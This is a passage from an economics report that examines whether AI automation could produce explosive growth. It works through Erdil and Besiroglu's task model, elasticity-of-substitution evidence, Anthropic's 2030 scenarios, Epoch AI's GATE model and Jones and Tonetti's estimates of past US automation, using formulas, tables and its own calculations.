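| Number of robots in the world | 6 years | 12% | *The industrial explosion* |
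| Yearly production of AI chips | about 1 year | 100% | 80,000 Hours |
| Yearly production of four-legged robots | 10 months | 130% | Epoch AI |
| Yearly production of humanoid robots | 6 months | 300% | Epoch AI |
| Electricity generation, early in the transition | 4 years, then 2 | 19%, then 41% | Binder |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels | 1.5 to 2 years | 41% to 59% | Binder |
| Self-replicating robots, at first | about 1 year | 100% | *The industrial explosion* |

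The estimate for self-replicating robots assumes current physical technology and abundant AI labour for planning and design. *The industrial explosion* presents this estimate as tentative and also describes an earlier stage, in which AI directs human manual workers. More productive workers, better-run organisations and a larger manual workforce could together raise physical output about tenfold. If this increase took less than nine years, growth could be explosive while the first robot factories and power stations were still being built.

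80,000 Hours says the speed of expansion ultimately depends on how quickly an economy can build a complete production loop of solar panels, chip plants and robots. Fruit flies reproduce a brain and a body in about a week, so the physical minimum time for such a loop may be very short. Nobody knows how close industry could get to that minimum. In the slower scenarios in 80,000 Hours' overview, growth accelerates over five to 20 years.

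#### China as a precedent

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that construction delays are manageable because explosive growth requires only twice China's best yearly growth rate of about 15%, and because AI could help with the building.

However, doubling the growth rate takes more than twice the investment. With an average delay of three years, an economy growing at 15% has to invest enough to grow at 22% without the delay, and one growing at 30% has to invest enough to grow at 57%. For every dollar of capital, the economy growing at 30% therefore has to save 2.6 times as much as the one growing at 15%, and 4.4 times as much as one growing at 10%, China's sustained rate (own arithmetic). China could also import advanced machinery, while the world as a whole has to make its own.

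AI could reduce this requirement by shortening the delay. If better planning and round-the-clock construction cut the delay from three years to one, the undelayed rate needed for 30% growth would fall from 57% to 39%. China's record makes growth of 10% to 15% easier to believe, but reaching 30% depends on cheap AI workers, much higher saving or much faster construction.

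## Partial automation and tasks that complement each other

The models so far assume that AI can do every task. If people still have to do some tasks, how much they can do may limit the whole economy, because many tasks are complements. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that output could still rise a hundredfold, a level effect big enough for more than a decade of explosive growth. They call this a worst-case argument and trust it less than their arguments based on research and cheap AI workers.

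### Deriving the hundredfold gain

Output in their model depends on a large number of equally important tasks:

Y = A × (average of I_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

I_i is the economy's input to task i, and ρ is negative because tasks are complements. AI can cheaply do all tasks except a share f.

1. Before automation, the economy spreads its inputs evenly. Every task gets the same input, I, and output is A × I.
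2. AI then supplies practically unlimited input to the automated tasks. Because ρ is negative, I_i^ρ falls to zero for these tasks, and they no longer limit output.
3. The original inputs, including the workers, move to the remaining tasks, so each of these gets I/f.
4. Output becomes A × [f × (I/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ), which equals A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

Output therefore rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). Written with the elasticity of substitution, the same factor is (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

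In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, 10% of tasks remain unautomated (f = 10%) and ρ is −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output rises 100-fold, by a factor of ten because automated work becomes abundant and by another factor of ten because each remaining task has ten times as many people working on it.

The growth rate depends on how long this takes. A hundredfold rise requires average growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years and 26% if it takes twenty (own arithmetic).

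### How easily can one task replace another?

The table shows the gain for different elasticities. The rows for ρ = −0.2, −0.4 and −2 come from Erdil and Besiroglu. The other rows and the last column are this report's own calculations.

| σ | ρ | Gain if f = 5% | Gain if f = 10% | Gain if f = 25% | Longest transition that averages 30% a year (f = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 10 billion | 49 million | 43,000 | 68 years |
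| 0.83 | −0.2 | 64 million | 1 million | 4,100 | 53 years |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 36,000 | 3,200 | 128 | 31 years |
| 0.5 | −1 | 400 | 100 | 16 | 17.5 years |
| 0.45 | −1.2 | 230 | 66 | 12 | 16 years |
| 0.33 | −2 | 89 | 32 | 8 | 13 years |
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 72 | 27 | 7 | 12.5 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu treat an elasticity of one third as conservative because they consider 0.45 to 0.87 the plausible range. They take this range from *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), a statistical review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies.

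A larger review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), points to lower values. It collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies covering many countries. The average was 0.9, but the review found strong publication bias. Researchers are more likely to report estimates that are positive and statistically significant, and when the data are noisy, only large estimates are significant. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5.

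Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries and that account for the price of capital. This lowers the estimate to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective, but the correction for publication bias doesn't depend on that choice.

At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 27-fold instead of 100-fold if people keep 10% of tasks (f = 10%). Growth then averages 39% a year if the transition takes ten years and 18% if it takes twenty. If people keep 25% of tasks, output rises only sevenfold, and the transition can last at most about seven and a half years for growth to average 30% a year (own arithmetic). Erdil and Besiroglu's unfavourable case is close to Gechert and colleagues' best estimate, and in that case explosive growth requires a fast transition.

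But there is a limit to how much a low elasticity can reduce the gain. Even if tasks could not replace one another at all, output could still rise by a factor of 1/f, because people would move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If f is 10%, output could rise tenfold, which is enough for explosive growth if it takes less than about nine years (own arithmetic).

#### Capital and labour are not tasks

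Both reviews measure how easily capital replaces labour, but the formula uses the elasticity between tasks, which can differ considerably. If wages rise and a supermarket replaces its cashiers with self-checkout machines, it uses more capital per worker, which raises the measured elasticity. But the machines do the same task as the cashiers, and adding more of them would not reduce the supermarket's need for someone to stack the shelves.

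The elasticity between tasks is therefore probably lower than the one between capital and labour. If half of the response behind a measured elasticity of 0.5 came from machines taking over tasks, the elasticity between tasks would be 0.25. With an f of 10%, the gain would then be 22-fold (own arithmetic).

There is little direct evidence on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, a common assumption that it traces to a study of three broad groups of occupations. The paper notes that estimates range from below one to above one, and that Jones and Tonetti assume a value lower than 0.5. If the true value were above one, tasks would not be complements, and the work still left to humans would not cap output.

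### When workers can't move and AI is scarce

The formula also assumes that all workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the people already doing them. If nobody moves, the gain is only f^(1/ρ). Output in the hundredfold example would then rise tenfold, or by a factor of 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3 (own arithmetic). Retraining displaced workers, such as accountants who become nurses, could therefore matter as much as the technology.

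Unlimited AI is a more extreme assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the human input, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimate that the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, too few to raise inputs noticeably.

Suppose that AI supplies m times the total human input, but only to automated tasks. Once m exceeds (1 − f)/f, people do only the remaining tasks, and the gain is

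[f^(1−ρ) + (1 − f)^(1−ρ) × m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The table applies this to an f of 10% (own calculations).

| σ | AI supplies 9 times human input | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 10 | 82 | 540 | 1 million |
| 0.71 | 10 | 76 | 370 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 26 | 27 | 27 |

If AI input is capped at 100 times the human input, a high elasticity of 0.83 gives an 82-fold gain instead of a millionfold one. At low elasticities, the cap hardly matters, because the human tasks constrain output first. If f is about 10%, a gain of roughly 25-fold to 80-fold is therefore more realistic than the thousands or millions in the first table.

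The level effect also depends on the price of AI. At $15,000 per AI worker, an AI workforce nine times the size of the American labour force of about 165 million would cost about $22 trillion, more than the country's output in 2019. An AI workforce a hundred times the size would cost about $250 trillion (own arithmetic). The constant-returns model depends on the same uncertain price, so the level effect is a less independent argument for explosive growth than it first appears.

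### Tasks that people want done by people

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that there is no good evidence on the value of f, and that nothing in the task model keeps it below 25%. AI might be unable to do some tasks, or it might cost more than people to do them. Laws might also require human supervision in courts and hospitals.

Customers may also prefer that people do some jobs. Computers play better chess than any human, but spectators still watch human tournaments, and many patients and parents might want a human therapist or teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if consumer prices reflect what people value, the same formula gives the rise in measured output, with σ now describing tastes instead of technology. They consider an f of 5% to 10% and an elasticity of 0.7 realistic, though they cite no estimate for either. With these values, output would rise by three to four orders of magnitude.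 They conclude that such preferences are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

If AI is limited to 100 times the human input, however, the rise is less than a hundredfold. That would still be enough for explosive growth over ten or fifteen years, so their conclusion may still hold, though by a much smaller margin than they suggest. They add that AI systems might one day own property and buy things, in which case human tastes would not set every price.

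Unreliable AI could be a more serious obstacle, because companies that can't trust AI systems to act as intended may keep people in many decision-making roles. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth could plausibly fail to happen if this left 25% of tasks to people and the elasticity were about a third. Output would then rise eightfold, which is 23% a year if spread over a decade.

They still consider it unlikely that such problems would block explosive growth. But supervision, regulation and customers' preferences all have more effect when the elasticity is low, so if one turns out to be a serious limit, the others probably will too.

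### Why the gains arrive late

Growth during a transition differs greatly from year to year, which the average doesn't show. When tasks are complements, automating a few of them raises output only a little, because the remaining tasks still limit output. The last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains. Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this with an economy that automates tasks at an even pace and ends up with 100 times its original output.

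The table shows growth in the first and last years of such a transition, assuming each automated task needs only a hundredth of its former input (own calculations). The elasticities of 2/3 and 1/6 correspond to two of the values they use.

| Time to full automation | σ = 2/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 13%, rising to 65% | 10%, rising to 110% | 6%, rising to 315% |
| 40 years | 6%, rising to 30% | 5%, rising to 50% | 3%, rising to 149% |
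| 100 years | 2%, rising to 11% | 2%, rising to 19% | 1%, rising to 57% |

The numbers for an elasticity of 0.5 also apply to the original example, in which AI is unlimited but people keep 10% of tasks. Annual growth averages 26% over twenty years but exceeds 30% in each of the last five years, so an average below the 30% threshold doesn't rule out explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu say it is hard to construct a case without explosive growth if full automation is possible, and give the example of automating 1% of tasks each year. But in the table, growth never exceeds 19% at this pace with an elasticity of 0.5. Their reply works better for transitions of up to 40 years, which they consider the slowest plausible case. They argue that even if full automation takes ten billion times as much training computation as the first AI with a noticeable economic effect, cheaper hardware and better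 software would close that gap fairly quickly.

#### Automation without acceleration

The pace need not be even. The last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first ones, and then growth can stay constant for centuries. Suppose that AI takes over a constant fraction θ of the *remaining* human tasks each year. The share f then shrinks at the rate θ, and because the gain is (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), output grows at the rate

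g = θ / (1 − σ)

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% annual growth. Growth would still be 2% after about 230 years, when machines would do 90% of today's human tasks. Reaching 30% growth would require automating about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, or 17% at an elasticity of 0.3 (own derivation, assuming that people build enough machines to keep up).

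The central idea in a 2018 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones is that spending shifts towards whatever remains hard to improve, which economists call a Baumol effect. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the model explains how past automation could coincide with steady growth and a stable division of income between workers and owners. It also allows for nearly complete automation with limited growth.

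The same model can produce a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Whether this could happen depends on which tasks AI automates (own derivation). If AI automates all tasks in production and research, growth accelerates when r + d is above 1, as in the earlier condition. If AI automates all research but people keep a fixed share of production tasks, adding machines eventually stops raising output. Only technology can then raise it, so d is effectively zero and r alone must exceed 1. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 0.3 is far below 1, and even the estimate for chess software is slightly below it.

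Research could also speed up automation. If a richer economy automates a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year, θ rises with output, and growth accelerates. Whether partial automation leads to steady or explosive growth therefore depends largely on how hard the last tasks are to automate and whether research makes this easier.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

A report from the AI company Anthropic, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, applies a task model to the near future of the United States. It divides jobs into cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers, and all others. In the model, AI can affect only the cognitive occupations. Each scenario specifies what AI can do by 2030, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity and how much of the work it does alone.

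| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on tasks done with AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

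Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, says output would double every 4.5 years at the extreme scenario's growth rate. That rate is about half the threshold for explosive growth, and it applies to one country. The extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI that companies adopt quickly. Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

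The model multiplies what AI can do by how much people use it, so better AI has no effect if adoption falls in proportion. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

Even the extreme scenario is at an early stage of automation, with AI doing 30% of the work that people did before, or 18% of all tasks including those already done by machines. Making these tasks 2.2 times as productive raises output by 13%. If AI did them for free, output would rise by 49%, because the other 82% of tasks would still limit output (own arithmetic). The model's productivity gain is also 13%, and most of the remaining rise in output comes from a capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI.

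#### What can accumulate in the model

Capital accumulates in Anthropic's model, but it can't feed back into growth as strongly as in Erdil and Besiroglu's. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock is 3% larger for every 1% rise in its rental price. They don't model saving explicitly or separate computers from other capital. In the extreme scenario, output is only 21% higher than without AI if capital responds a third as strongly, and 43% higher if its supply is unlimited at today's return.

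The model also includes research, funded by a slowly rising share of output. Its returns to research are 0.35, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.32. Yet by 2030 the extreme scenario adds just 0.6% to the stock of ideas, because research takes decades to take full effect and depends on physical tasks that AI can't do.

The model leaves out two important channels. Robots can't take over physical work, which is the main reason the simulations end in 2030. Research also doesn't help AI automate more tasks or perform them better. Any self-improvement is already included in the assumed productivity gains, so it can't speed up as the economy grows. Korinek and colleagues therefore say that their model can't generate the singularities in Aghion, Jones and Jones, and that its effects on innovation are probably a lower bound.

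According to Anthropic, economists who read an early draft disagreed about the scenarios. Some thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The 15% result is evidence that growth could accelerate sharply while people still do most tasks. It is weak evidence against growth of 30% later, because the model stops before most of the gains from automation would arrive. The model also leaves out robots and the link from research to further automation.

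## The GATE model and its added frictions

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) makes AI progress depend on investment, whereas Anthropic's scenarios take it as given. Higher output funds more computing power, which automates more tasks and raises output further. Epoch AI released the model in March 2025 with a technical paper, *GATE* (2025), and an online version in which anyone can change the assumptions. Erdil started the project and Besiroglu coordinated it, so GATE extends their earlier argument and is not an independent check on it.

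### From investment to AI workers

GATE simulates the world economy year by year. A single planner divides each year's output among consumption, AI chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also splits computing power between training AI systems and running them. Investment then affects output in five steps.

1. Spending on chips adds to the stock of computing power, 30% of which wears out each year. At first, a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP a year. Rapid expansion costs extra. Adding as many chips in a year as the world already has would cost ten times their usual price (own arithmetic from the default values).
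2. Research makes chips cheaper and software more efficient. Multiplying physical computing power by software efficiency gives effective compute, the model's measure of AI resources.
3. More effective compute for training lets AI do more tasks.
4. Effective compute for running AI systems determines how many AI workers each automated task gets.
5. Human and AI workers combine with ordinary capital to produce output, which the planner divides up again.

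The third step relies on an assumed curve. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and the share f then rises with training compute C:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(C / C₀) / log(C₁ / C₀)

By default, C₀ is about 10^30.5 FLOP and C₁, the amount needed for full automation, is 10^36.5 FLOP. Each tenfold increase between the two automates another 15% of tasks. The default C₁ comes from a 2020 estimate based on the human brain and evolution, and *GATE* gives a range from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. The model also lets AI systems handle harder tasks by running longer, which multiplies C by about 300. Automation can therefore begin with a training run of 10^28 FLOP, about 200 times the largest at the start of 2025 (own arithmetic).

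In GATE, AI workers are cheap for easy tasks and expensive for hard ones. Replacing one worker for a year takes 10^15 FLOP for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. At the starting price of chips, that costs a tenth of a cent for the easiest task, 50 cents for a task 30% of the way up the scale and $1 million for the hardest (own arithmetic). Tasks that the latest system can do only by running for longer cost up to 100,000 times more. The hardest tasks cost far more than the $15,000 in Erdil and Besiroglu's base case, so GATE depends on computing becoming much cheaper before full automation.

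How much cheaper compute becomes depends on the returns to research, which Epoch AI's documentation counts among the most influential parameters. It lists returns of 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software. The exponents in the technical paper imply only 1.8 and 0.44 (own arithmetic), because they account for some research spending pushing up prices instead of increasing research effort.

The production function is

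Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

where E combines the work done on all tasks, using the same formula for complementary tasks as before. The default ρ is −0.65, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61. Epoch AI derived it from Knoblach and colleagues' range for capital and labour, even though GATE sets the elasticity between those two at 1.

The planner chooses investment to maximise people's satisfaction from consumption over their lifetimes, discounting the future by 5% a year. In the default version, the planner knows in advance that AI will eventually do every task. Once AI does every task, GATE behaves like an AK model.

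### What GATE leaves out

GATE holds total factor productivity, A, constant, so research can improve AI chips and software but not medicines, materials or farming. *GATE* explains that including research that raises A would often produce hyperbolic growth, which the model's solution method cannot easily handle. Leaving it out makes the model's growth too slow, especially late in automation, when AI could do most research.

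Other omissions make *GATE* too fast. In the model, an AI system with enough computing power can do any task, including physical work, without a robot. The planner can use AI for a task as soon as this is worthwhile, without having to persuade companies, retrain managers or wait for regulators. *GATE* also leaves out shortages of training data and the power of large AI companies to restrict supply. By default, land and natural resources have no weight in production.

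The model does not calculate wages, prices or interest rates, so economists can't check it against financial markets. Those markets would probably react to expected explosive growth before it arrived.

### Fast growth at 30% automation

Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), reports growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%. The lower part of that range is not explosive. Two of the model's developers, Potlogea and Ho, give more detailed results in a later article, *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). They find that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it reaches 30% when AI can do about 50% to 70%. They had expected explosive growth, but not so early.

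A much simpler calculation gives similar numbers (own derivation). It assumes that AI workers are abundant on automated tasks and that people move to the remaining ones. With a ρ of −0.65, automating 1% of the remaining tasks raises E by about 2.5%. *GATE* puts the current trend in training compute at about a tenfold increase every two years. On its automation curve, that trend automates 7.5% of all tasks a year. When AI can already do 30% of tasks, this 7.5% is 11% of the remaining tasks, so E grows by 27% a year. Output then grows by 18% a year if the stock of ordinary capital is fixed and by 27% if it keeps pace. At 60% automation, the corresponding rates of output growth are 31% and 48%.

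The growth rate at a given level of automation therefore depends mainly on ρ and on how steep the automation curve is. If full automation needed 10^41 FLOP, the top of the technical paper's range, the same trend in computing would give growth of 13% to 19% at 30% automation. The planner's investment matters more for how soon the economy reaches 30% automation than for how fast it grows at that point.

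The share of tasks AI can do today is also hard to observe, so economists can't easily test the predicted link between that share and growth. The starting value of 10% is a rough calibration, based partly on computing's share of world output and partly on a study of how automation changed work between 1987 and 2017.

### Adding three frictions

The developers added three optional frictions because the default results looked too extreme. Potlogea and Ho switch on all three. Growth is then 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years of the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

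#### Research that benefits competitors

Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, because others learn from it. The planner in GATE therefore underestimates what research will achieve. Potlogea and Ho set this friction to 10, so the planner counts only a tenth of each dollar spent on research.

However, the equations apply diminishing returns after dividing the spending. With an exponent of 0.14, a tenth of the spending produces 72% of the progress, so the planner underestimates progress by only 28% (own arithmetic). The friction also does not affect spending on chips. This may be why Potlogea and Ho find that it barely changes AI investment in 2025.

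#### Investors who doubt full automation

Under the second friction, the planner faces a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will reach 100%. This uncertainty makes heavy early investment less attractive. Together with the research friction, it reduces AI investment in the first year from 24% of world output to about 15%.

The planner's doubt disappears once AI can do more than 30% of tasks. In every simulation, the true limit is the highest one the planner considers possible, which here is full automation. The friction can therefore delay automation, but it cannot represent a world in which the true limit is lower.

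#### Workers who never change jobs

In *GATE*, people move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones by default, and they never move when the third friction is turned on. Both assumptions are extreme, and the model has no setting in between.

In the simple calculation, this friction alone reduces growth at 40% automation from 21–32% to 12–19%. The 12% figure matches Potlogea and Ho's result with all three frictions. But their simulation keeps ρ at its default value, and the friction has a much larger effect when tasks are harder to substitute. The table assumes that automation advances by 7.5% of all tasks a year (own calculations). The lower figure in each range is for a fixed stock of ordinary capital, and the higher one is for capital that grows as fast as output.

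| Elasticity between tasks | Growth at 40% automation, workers move freely | Growth at 40% automation, workers never move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 21% to 32% | 12% to 19% |
| 0.5 | 16% to 25% | 8% to 13% |
| 0.3 | 12% to 18% | 3% to 5% |

If workers could not move and the elasticity were 0.3, Gechert and colleagues' preferred estimate, growth would still be close to today's rate when AI could do 40% of all tasks. Potlogea and Ho say that growth usually still accelerates greatly even with much stricter values of ρ, but they do not report results for strict values combined with the three frictions.

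#### Why explosive growth survives

None of these frictions can hold growth down once automation is complete. By then, investors no longer doubt that full automation is possible, and workers have no tasks left to move to. Underestimating research can still slow progress, but AI workers are now an input the economy can accumulate, and growth depends on how cheaply it can build them.

Explosive growth around full automation is therefore weak evidence that GATE is robust. Every simulation uses the same automation curve, which ends at 100%, assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for people on automated tasks, and leaves out robots and slow diffusion. A stronger test would change those assumptions, for example by requiring a robot for each AI worker in a physical job or by making companies wait several years before they could use a new system. The 12% figure is more informative, because people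 still do most tasks at that point and the reallocation friction still has an effect.

The documentation warns that GATE is likely to make poor predictions near and after full automation. The numerical method adds further doubt, because the model is too complex to solve exactly, so a program starts with a guess about each year's investment and improves it step by step. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a later article that uses GATE as a programming test for AI, reports that the model has more than forty parameters and add-ons that can make its simulations especially unstable. Potlogea and Ho's simulation with frictions uses all of those add-ons.

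### $25 trillion in the first year

GATE's investment figures are easier to check than its automation levels. In the default simulation, the optimal level of AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion. The technical paper puts actual spending on computing for AI in 2024 at roughly $200 billion, less than a hundredth of that. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure project, would be 2% of the $25 trillion.

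Actual investment has since remained far below GATE's figure. If the whole world spent the same share of output on information-processing equipment as the United States, which Trammell and Korinek put at less than 2%, the total would be about $2 trillion a year (own arithmetic). GATE's figure is also almost as large as total world saving, which is 27% of output according to the documentation.

In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, more than seven times the 3.1% that the International Monetary Fund expects for 2026. Potlogea and Ho call the default results "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely.

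They attribute the high investment to the large potential gain from automation. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that could go to the owners of AI after full automation. If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward by six months would justify spending $25 trillion (own arithmetic). But a planner who cares about everyone's consumption would count only additional output as a gain, not income moved from workers to the owners of AI.

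Potlogea and Ho are less sure why real investors spend so little. Investors don't capture all the benefits of research, and there are doubts about full automation, but these explain only part of the gap, since 15% of world output would still be about $16 trillion. Investors may also expect regulation or special taxes on AI profits, or worry about the cost of robots. Some may dislike unfamiliar risks, copy other investors or assume that the future will resemble the past. GATE may also be wrong in ways that investors can see.

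Potlogea and Ho still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weak because the model assumes that investors know how much computing full automation requires, although the model's own range for that number spans eight orders of magnitude. The error in the first simulated year is also so large that a mistake in the model is a more likely explanation than a mistake by almost every investor. Epoch AI says in the documentation that the simulations show optimal choices under the model's assumptions and are not its forecasts. The *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as work still to do.

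The investment gap mainly undermines GATE's predicted dates. With a hundredth of the planned spending, the largest training runs would grow much more slowly, and 30% automation would arrive later. Growth could still be fast at that point if the automation curve and ρ were right.

### What economists make of it

Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, economists who discuss GATE in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of 23% world growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Output would have to rise by an average of 23% across the whole economy, including housing, cleaning and hand-dug mines. Growth could also reach that rate as a rebound if much of the economy were destroyed in 2026, as Benzell jokes, but the condition about earlier peaks would exclude that case.

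Their criticism of the structure matters more. GATE uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so in the model driving buses substitutes for trimming hedges as well as any other task does. In reality, washing and cutting hair go together, while a podcast is usable without a transcript. Fradkin adds that automating a task may do little for productivity. Software now writes the podcast's transcripts, but without it there would probably be none. Both also regard the automation curve as largely made up, though it is the most important part of the model.

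The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the technical paper for Epoch AI, is much more favourable. He praises its treatment of chips and software and recommends publication in an economics journal. But he warns that many of the qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed widely across the economy. For example, AI that now does routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. Golub also questions whether companies do too little AI research, since they ignore the risks it creates for others and could overinvest in a race for monopoly profits.

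The technical paper acknowledges that a constant ρ is too simple and that the relationship between humans and AI will probably change. It describes the planner as a reasonable approximation if markets are competitive. Potlogea and Ho reply more generally that GATE has critics on both sides. Some AI researchers find it too cautious because it omits productivity growth and rapid self-improvement of AI software without more chips. Potlogea and Ho also worry that adding frictions until the results look normal would force the model to give a desired answer.

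That concern is fair for frictions chosen for their results, but not for those supported by independent evidence. Robots cost money and companies take time to adopt new technology, regardless of how either affects growth. Errors in opposite directions also may not cancel out. Omitting robots and slow adoption matters most in the early years, when GATE's predictions are furthest from reality, while omitting research matters most near full automation. Adding all three could make predicted growth slower at first and faster later.

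Potlogea and Ho consider the probability that growth could exceed 30% a year by the end of the century, and reject values below 1% or above 99%. GATE is compatible with that view but can't narrow the range much, because it assumes full automation rather than deriving it.

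## Jones and Tonetti's model fitted to past US automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, then project the process forward. GATE's developers, by contrast, had to assume how quickly AI takes over tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075. In the faster one, income becomes infinite around 2060, though growth in 2040 is only about 10%. They call the work preliminary, and some important numbers changed between January and March 2026.

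### Measuring past automation

The model has many complementary tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links because the scarcest ones limit output. Machines or people can do each task:

Y_i = k_i × K_i + l_i × L_i

Y_i is the amount of task i done, K_i and L_i are the machines and workers assigned to it, and k_i and l_i are their productivities. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people.

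Jones and Tonetti measured how often this happened using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed essential tasks for each sector, such as engine assembly in car making, and estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. Every task had to be one that people could do and that already existed in 1950. For private business as a whole, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the *remaining* human tasks each year.

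From this rate, Jones and Tonetti work out how fast machines improved.

1. When machines take over a task, workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises their measured productivity. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points a year.
2. The part of productivity growth that the model assigns to labour was 2.3% a year. That leaves −0.1% for everything else, including any improvement in how well people do their tasks.
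3. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so better machines have to explain about 1.3 points.
4. Machines received about 35% of income. To add 1.3 points overall, they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

In the first step, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines. If the newly automated tasks used more labour than average, the true gap would be larger than 3.6 points, and if they used less, it could be smaller. They note that future research could test this assumption.

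In the January slides, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 6.2 points for private business and at least about 5 points across sectors. In the March draft, they lower the cross-sector figure to at least about 3 points, mainly because the elasticity fell from 0.5 to 0.3; the data on productivity and automation hardly changed.

The estimate of the automation rate matters even more. If ChatGPT overstated the rate by a factor of two, the minimum gap for private business would be 0.1 points instead of 3.6. Machines might still have improved much faster than people, but this method would no longer show it.

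### How much growth came from automation?

Automation adds nothing to growth if it is defined as only the switch from worker to machine, because a firm replaces a clerk with a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves in ways the clerk would not have.

Jones and Tonetti therefore also ask how much less the US would have grown if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after a certain year.

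| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Remaining tasks automated per year | Machines' minimum lead over people, in points per year | Growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
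| Retail trade, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

The 87% is high partly because the freeze starts in 1950, which gives the losses more time to build up. It also varies with the elasticity, from 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, gives the answer as "around half".

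Jones and Tonetti don't report how much growth would be lost if the automation rate were halved. With a minimum gap of 0.1 points, the guaranteed loss for private business would be at most about 3%, by this report's calculation. The historical evidence that automation drove most growth is therefore only as reliable as ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti plan to refine and repeat.

### What unlimited software would add

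Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which AI makes some tasks free and unlimited. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer, the figure Jones uses in talks. With the paper's preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain is 0.9%.

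Like the earlier formula for workers who never change jobs, this one applies if the programmers freed by automation stay idle. If everyone moved to the remaining tasks, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). This change makes little difference for software but a large one for cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half of all labour and a third of GDP (own calculations).

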